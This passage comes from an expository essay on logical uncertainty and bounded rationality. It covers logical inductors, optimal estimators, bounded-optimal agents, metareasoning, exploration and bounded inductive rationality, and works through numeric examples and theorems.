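Garrabrant and colleagues don't discuss optimal estimators in their survey of related work. They do credit Scott Aaronson with arguing that any account of logical uncertainty needs complexity theory, and Aaronson also advised Kosoy and Appel on a draft. In a September 2016 comment on Yuan's post, the mathematician Terence Tao pointed to a third approach, Boaz Barak's proposal for a "Bayesian" flavour of complexity theory, though he said it did not yet have much of a rigorous framework.

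Among the older theories that Kosoy and Appel discuss, Jack Lutz's resource-bounded measure comes closest to linking the two frameworks. It uses betting strategies with limited computing time to define when an infinite sequence looks random to a polynomial-time observer. Kosoy and Appel consider it closely related to their own idea of probabilities for such an observer, but leave the formal comparison to future work.

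## Modelling agents that think and choose

Logical inductors and optimal estimators model belief, but an agent also has to decide when to stop thinking and what to do. For example, an agent that gives 7614829 a 24% chance of being prime still has to decide whether to spend another minute testing divisors before betting on the answer. How far either framework helps with these decisions depends on the kind of agent.

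### Idealised, bounded and bounded-optimal agents

An idealised agent has unlimited time to think, but a computer must be able to carry out every step. A bounded agent has a fixed amount of time and memory, which it may use well or badly. A bounded-optimal agent runs the best program its hardware can run.

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) defines bounded optimality exactly. Let V(l, M, E) be the average utility that program l achieves on machine M over a set of environments E, each with its own probability. The program is bounded optimal if no other program for M has a higher V. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of those that play chess has the best expected score under tournament rules, although nobody knows which.

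The best program depends on the environment as well as the machine. In one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, an agent has three decision rules that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and recommend actions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. When the deadline arrives, it acts on the best rule that has finished. If it knows that the deadline is in 8 seconds, it should run only the slowest rule. But if the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the next 10 seconds, the slowest rule has only a 30% chance of finishing in time and yields 0.21 on average, while the 5-second rule yields 0.25.

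A logical inductor models the beliefs of an idealised agent. Its prices for decidable sentences are eventually right, but possibly far too late to be useful. Russell and Subramanian call the corresponding property of agents calculative rationality, and give the example of a chess program that finds the right move but takes 10^50 times too long. Garrabrant and colleagues expect logical inductors to replace logically omniscient reasoners in formal models, for instance in economics and game theory. Stopping the algorithm after a billion steps would give a bounded agent, but none of the theorems would apply to its prices. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) similarly criticises the theory for setting no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and not estimating how much computation a task will need.

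An optimal polynomial-time estimator is closer to bounded optimality, because its definition compares whole programs. But the definition allows any polynomial running time, so a program that takes 10^50 × k steps on questions of size k still counts as efficient. It also scores programs by their squared error, whatever the consequences of an error. The definition more closely resembles asymptotic bounded optimality, a weaker standard from Russell and Subramanian. A program meets this standard if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well as any rival on all sufficiently complex problems.

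### The cost of thinking

Savage's complaint about the remote digit of π was, in effect, that a theory of rational choice should account for the cost of thinking. Suppose you can have either 60 cents or a share that pays a dollar if a remote binary digit of π is 1, which you think has a probability of 50%. Without calculating the digit, you should take the 60 cents. If you calculate it first, you get a dollar half the time and 60 cents otherwise, or 80 cents on average. The calculation is therefore worth 20 cents, and you should skip it if it costs 30 cents.

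Working this out also takes time. Reasoning about which computations to perform is called metareasoning, and Russell and Subramanian point out that it is often harder than the original problem. Their solution is to judge the whole program, including any metareasoning, by the utility it achieves. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald had earlier developed a method for doing part of the metareasoning in advance, so that a program can quickly estimate how a computation would affect its choice of action. In 2012, Nicholas Hay and three co-authors analysed programs that choose which possible futures to simulate before they act. The value of a simulation comes entirely from improving the final choice.

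Neither a logical inductor nor an optimal estimator has to do any of this. The logical induction algorithm works through its list of traders in a fixed order, whether or not they are relevant to the user's question. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can make it concentrate on Goldbach's conjecture. Kosoy and Appel construct one of their estimators by running every program up to a certain length on solved examples, for a preset number of steps, and keeping the most accurate. An optimal estimator may save time on easy questions, but this doesn't make it better under the definition, which treats all polynomial running times alike.

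Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that a separate program could direct the computation and consult a partly trained logical inductor about which mathematical facts are related. Sometimes the program would decide to train the inductor further. They call these ideas "purely speculative".

The inductor's prices contain the kind of information an agent needs to decide which lemma to settle. Suppose a conjecture T costs 60 cents, and an agent must choose between a share of T and 50 cents in cash. Lemma A has a probability of 50%, and the conditional price of T is 90 cents if A is true and 30 cents if it is false. If the agent settles A before choosing, it takes the share when A is true and the cash when A is false, for an average of 70 cents, so settling A is worth 10 cents. Settling lemma B would move the price of T only to 62 or 58 cents. The agent would take the share either way, so settling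 B is worth nothing.

However, these sums are only as accurate as the prices, and no theorem guarantees that the prices are accurate on a particular day. The program also can't calculate in general how many more days of training will bring a price close to its limit, because no computable bound exists. It could use the inductor to forecast how likely the price of T is to change by a given day, but the accuracy of that forecast is guaranteed only in the long run. I would therefore treat the proposal as a way to describe good metareasoning and expect little from the published algorithm in practice. A more practical version might use a few fast traders in a limited field of mathematics and find the prices with standard approximation methods. Garrabrant and colleagues describe such a design but had not tested it.

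### Acting on conditional beliefs

Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10 each day. It uses a logical inductor to estimate its expected payment conditional on each action, and takes the action with the higher expectation. It ought to learn to take $10, but with some logical inductors it takes $5 forever.

The trouble comes from bets on actions that the agent doesn't take. A conditional bet that taking $10 pays nothing is called off if the agent takes $5, and the trader gets its money back. The algorithm's guarantee allows any single trader to start with most of the wealth. If such a trader makes this bet heavily enough, the agent takes $5, and the trader can make the same bet the next day. Its bets on the $5 action are accurate, so it doesn't lose money on those either. The false belief about $10 survives because it stops the agent from taking $10 and finding out.

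One remedy is exploration. If the market gives an action a probability below, say, 1%, the agent takes that action regardless of its expected payment. This produces evidence about both actions, and the agent learns to take $10 on nearly all days. But an agent that makes many decisions could suffer a disaster on one of the days when it explores.

Exploration can also give misleading evidence. Suppose the agent also receives a bonus of $100 times the market's probability that the agent will take $5. An agent that takes $5 on 99% of days gets about $104 on a typical day, and one that takes $10 on 99% of days gets about $11. But the market can't predict which days are exploratory, so on those days the bonus is the same whatever the agent does. Taking $10 then always looks $5 better, and the agent settles on it. This is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor rewards people for what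 it expects them to do. Philosophers disagree about the right choice, and some would defend taking $10.

Benson-Tilsen, in *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, tried to supply the missing evidence by training an inductor on what other agents in a series had done and what traders had predicted. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* defends conditional beliefs in principle, arguing that a bookie can exploit an agent whose expectations about an action differ from its expectations conditional on taking it. But it acknowledges that agents who follow this rule behave foolishly in the Troll Bridge problem, where a troll blows up a bridge if an agent crosses it because of faulty reasoning. The agent can convince itself that crossing would show its reasoning to be faulty, so it refuses to cross a bridge that would have been safe.

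Kosoy and Appel propose replacing expected utility, which is usually too hard to calculate exactly, with an optimal estimator. However, an agent that picks the plan with the highest estimate will tend to pick one that is overestimated. Suppose an estimator is exactly right about 999,999 plans, all worth at most 0.9, but assigns a value of 1 to one other plan, which is worthless. Its mean squared error over the million plans is 0.000001, but the agent picks the worthless plan every time. To avoid this, the distribution of questions would have to give more weight to the plans the agent chooses, which depend on the estimator. Kosoy and Appel mention that they constructed systems of estimators for questions that depend on the estimators themselves, and that these could model games between bounded agents, but they left the results out of their paper.

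### Bounded inductive rationality

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids estimating the value of untaken actions. In each of a sequence of rounds, the agent chooses one option from a finite set, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't define what reward the other options would have given. It also treats each round separately, so the agent seeks the highest immediate reward and ignores effects on later rounds.

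The agent's competitors are programs called hypotheses. In each round a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The theory can use any set of hypotheses, such as all those that run within a certain time limit. An agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, if it meets two conditions:

- Its estimates don't exceed its rewards on average in the limit.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent has tested it by following its recommendations, and its record has fallen without limit. The record is the sum of (reward − promise) over the tests, and it must fall without limit along the rounds in which the hypothesis promises more than the agent.

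Suppose each round offers a choice between a known amount x and the value, 0 or 1, of a remote binary digit of π. If the digits are unpredictable to the agent and average ½, three hypotheses would have roughly these records:

| Recommendation | Promise | Record after 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Take x | x | 0 |
| Take the digit | 0.49 | +10 |
| Take the digit | 0.90 | −400 |

The only hypothesis the agent may keep rejecting is the one that promises 0.90, so its estimate must eventually be at least x and at least 0.49. Similar hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on raise the bound of 0.49 towards ½. Since the estimates can't exceed the rewards on average, the agent must earn an average of at least the larger of x and ½. To do this, it must take the digit when x is below ½ and take x when x is above ½, in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

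Comparing a policy's rewards with its promises corrects for policies being tested in different rounds. Suppose each option is a number, and the agent receives the number it picks. Always picking the largest number is the best policy, but it could have a lower average reward than a worse policy if the agent tried it only in rounds where all the numbers were small. Its rewards would still always match its promises, because it can promise exactly the largest number in each round.

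Oesterheld and colleagues construct a BRIA by holding an auction in each round. Every hypothesis has some wealth and bids the reward it promises, or its whole wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its own estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Suppose the hypothesis that promises 0.90 for the digit starts with a wealth of 2. If its reward averages ½ per win, it has ½ left after four wins and can no longer outbid a hypothesis that promises a guaranteed 0.6.

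All hypotheses also receive an allowance, which gives poor ones another chance. In round n, hypothesis number i might receive 1/(n × i²). Each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount over time, so if the agent keeps rejecting a hypothesis for lack of wealth, that hypothesis must have lost an unlimited amount in tests. This proves the second condition. The first condition holds because the agent's total overestimation can't exceed the total allowance, which is only about 24 after a million rounds.

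With this allowance, good hypotheses may take a very long time to win. If other bids stay at ½, hypothesis number 100 needs about 10^2171 rounds to accumulate enough to win. An allowance of 1/(√n × i²) would cut this to about 6 million rounds, but would raise the bound on average overestimation after a million rounds from 0.00002 to 0.003.

The auction needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses. Some extra time is unavoidable, because a hypothesis with as much time as the agent could run the agent's program, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. It would outpromise the agent whenever the agent's estimate was below 1, and the agent would never test it.

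### What a BRIA can earn, alone and against others

If an efficient program can always identify an option that pays at least some known amount when the agent takes it, a BRIA's average reward is eventually at least as high as the average of those amounts. Oesterheld and colleagues apply this result to a choice that leads a logically omniscient agent into contradiction. The first option pays ½. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew its own choice in advance would always prefer the option it was not going to choose. A BRIA learns to take the certain ½ almost every time, because the second option pays 0 whenever the BRIA takes it.

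Many theories of learning aim instead to minimise regret, the difference between the agent's reward and the best reward available. This can lead to worse results when rewards depend on the agent's own behaviour. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, an agent chooses option A with probability p. Option A gives a reward of ¼ + p/2, and option B gives p/4 more. An agent that always chooses A gets 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, because B would have given 1. An agent that always chooses B has no regret but gets only 0.25.

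When two BRIAs play a game against each other, each eventually averages at least the reward it could guarantee itself with a single fixed action. Suppose that in a Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 0.75 and mutual defection gives each 0.25, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A player can guarantee 0.25 by defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any pattern of play that gives both players more than 0.25, some pair of BRIAs comes arbitrarily close to it. Two BRIAs can therefore cooperate nearly all the time, even though each considers only its reward in the current round.

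The proof depends on when the tests take place. For example, two agents could cooperate in 96% of rounds and always estimate a reward of 0.3. In the remaining rounds, one agent tests an action while the other defects. A hypothesis that recommends defection and promises 0.9 receives only 0.25 in each test, so the agent may reject it. But a hypothesis that recommends cooperation and promises 0.7 also fails these tests, although the reward for cooperation is 0.75 in 96% of rounds. Under the criterion, the agent can choose which rounds count as tests, provided that it followed the hypothesis's recommendation in them. I think this makes the result weaker support for cooperation than it may seem. The result shows that the criterion permits cooperation, but the criterion equally permits almost constant defection, and the result doesn't show what two agents using the auction would do.

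The theory keeps several features of logical induction, including efficient competitors, limited wealth and guarantees that hold only in the long run. It drops the deductive process and the prices for every sentence, so it loses the results about coherence. Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether a modified criterion could restore coherence, and conjecture that logical inductors with some randomness could be used to build BRIAs. Like logical induction, the theory can't be used to guide a single decision. It also doesn't account for later rounds, so it can't represent a test that does permanent damage.

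### What if Fermat's last theorem were false?

An agent whose program will take $5 may ask what would happen if it took $10. Since the program is fixed, the question supposes something logically false, which makes it a counterpossible. Garrabrant and colleagues discuss a mathematical example, Fermat's last theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. In 1993, mathematicians could say that if the theorem were false, there would be an elliptic curve (a curve given by a certain kind of cubic equation) without a property called modularity. After the theorem was proved in 1994, the logical answer became less useful, because supposing the theorem false led to a contradiction, and everything follows from a contradiction, including that 1 equals 2.

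Before Fermat's last theorem was proved, a logical inductor could have given a sensible answer about what would follow if it were false. Suppose "Fermat's last theorem is false" costs 5 cents, and "Fermat's last theorem is false and some elliptic curve is not modular" costs 4.9 cents. The probability that such a curve exists, given that the theorem is false, is then 98%. If "Fermat's last theorem is false and 1 = 2" costs almost nothing, the conditional probability that 1 = 2 is close to zero.

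Once the deductive process has released the theorem, all these prices go to zero. A price of 0.001 cents for the condition and 0.0002 cents for the combination would give a conditional probability of 20%, but a tiny error in either price could change this to almost anything. The general theorem about conditional prices doesn't help, because adding the condition as an axiom makes the theory inconsistent, and any prices then meet the logical induction criterion. One could use the prices from before the proof, but no theorem guarantees they were sensible on any particular day.

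Optimal estimators offer a guarantee for a different kind of counterpossible. If two estimators, P and Q, are both F♯-optimal on the questions in a distribution that satisfy some condition, then they nearly agree on those questions (Kosoy and Appel, Theorem 5.3). The errors of each are almost uncorrelated with P − Q, so for the true answer f, the averages of (P − f)(P − Q) and (Q − f)(P − Q) are both close to zero. Their difference is the average of (P − Q)², which must therefore also be close to zero.

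Theorem 5.4 extends this agreement to questions where the condition fails, provided that efficient programs can't easily detect the failure. Let α be the fraction of questions that satisfy the condition, and let R be an F♯-optimal estimator of whether a question satisfies it. The theorem requires R to be at least εα on every question, for some positive ε. The proof has three steps:

1. The errors of R are almost uncorrelated with (P − Q)². The average of R × (P − Q)² is therefore close to α times the average of (P − Q)² where the condition holds.
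2. By Theorem 5.3, the average of (P − Q)² where the condition holds is small.
3. Since R is at least εα everywhere, the average of (P − Q)² over all questions is at most about 1/ε times the average where the condition holds.

If the condition holds for half the questions and R is always ½, then ε is 1, and the estimators agree about as well over all questions as they do where the condition holds. If R falls to 0.01 on some questions, ε falls to 0.02 and the bound is 50 times weaker.

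The unpredictable bit from the previous section, which f(x) and y together determine, gives an example. Suppose the task is to say whether this bit differs from the first bit of y. When the unpredictable bit is 1, the answer is yes exactly when y starts with 0. An estimator that is optimal on the questions where the bit is 1 must still give nearly those same answers, on average, when the bit is 0. It therefore gives a stable answer to "what if this bit were 1?" even when f(x) and y logically imply that the bit is 0.

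The theorem doesn't apply to Fermat's last theorem, which is a single statement with no distribution of questions around it. Even if someone supplied a distribution, the condition "Fermat's last theorem is false" would hold for none of the questions, so α would be zero, but it has to be positive. The result also shows only that estimators agree on average, not that they agree about any particular question or that their shared answer is what would follow if the condition were true.

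The requirement that failure be hard to detect also limits how useful the theorem is for decisions. Kosoy and Appel note that answers to "what if" questions might help with paradoxes in decision theory. But an agent that can easily predict that it won't take $10 gives taking it a probability near zero, so ε is tiny and the theorem guarantees almost nothing. Exploration would keep the probability up, but the agent would sometimes take the worse action.

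### Later selves and worst cases

The self-trust theorem covers an agent's later beliefs but not its later choices, which the agent might want to bind even if it trusts those beliefs completely. Suppose an agent will soon learn whether a certain bit is 0 or 1, then choose between $5 and $10. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets $100, provided that a reliable predictor, who doesn't know the bit, expects it to take $5 when the bit is 0. Before learning the bit, the agent's best plan is to take $5 if the bit is 0 and $10 if it is 1, which is worth $57.50 on average. But once the agent learns that the bit is 0, it can gain $5 by taking the $10 instead. If the predictor foresees this, the agent gets only $10 in either case.

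A Bayesian agent can avoid this by choosing a complete plan using its original probabilities. A logical inductor has no fixed original probabilities to return to, because thinking changes its prices in ways other than conditioning. Demski has continued to work on trust between successive agents, including when an agent would want its successor to make decisions the way it does. This extends logical induction's concern with self-trust from beliefs to choices, which the self-trust theorem doesn't cover.

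Kosoy's later research takes a different approach to agents that can't model their environment exactly. In infra-Bayesianism, which she and Appel began to publish in 2020, an agent's beliefs are a set of probability distributions, and it chooses the policy with the best expected reward in the worst case. If it believes only that a bet pays a dollar with a probability between 30% and 70%, it will prefer a certain 40 cents. In 2024 Kosoy applied this idea to repeated choices among options whose rewards are only partly predictable, and proved bounds on the agent's regret. Like the theory of optimal estimators, this work aims to prove guarantees for agents with limited models, but it doesn't rely on a single best guess. Its regret bounds are also stated in terms of rounds of play, whereas the theory of optimal estimators limits steps of computation.
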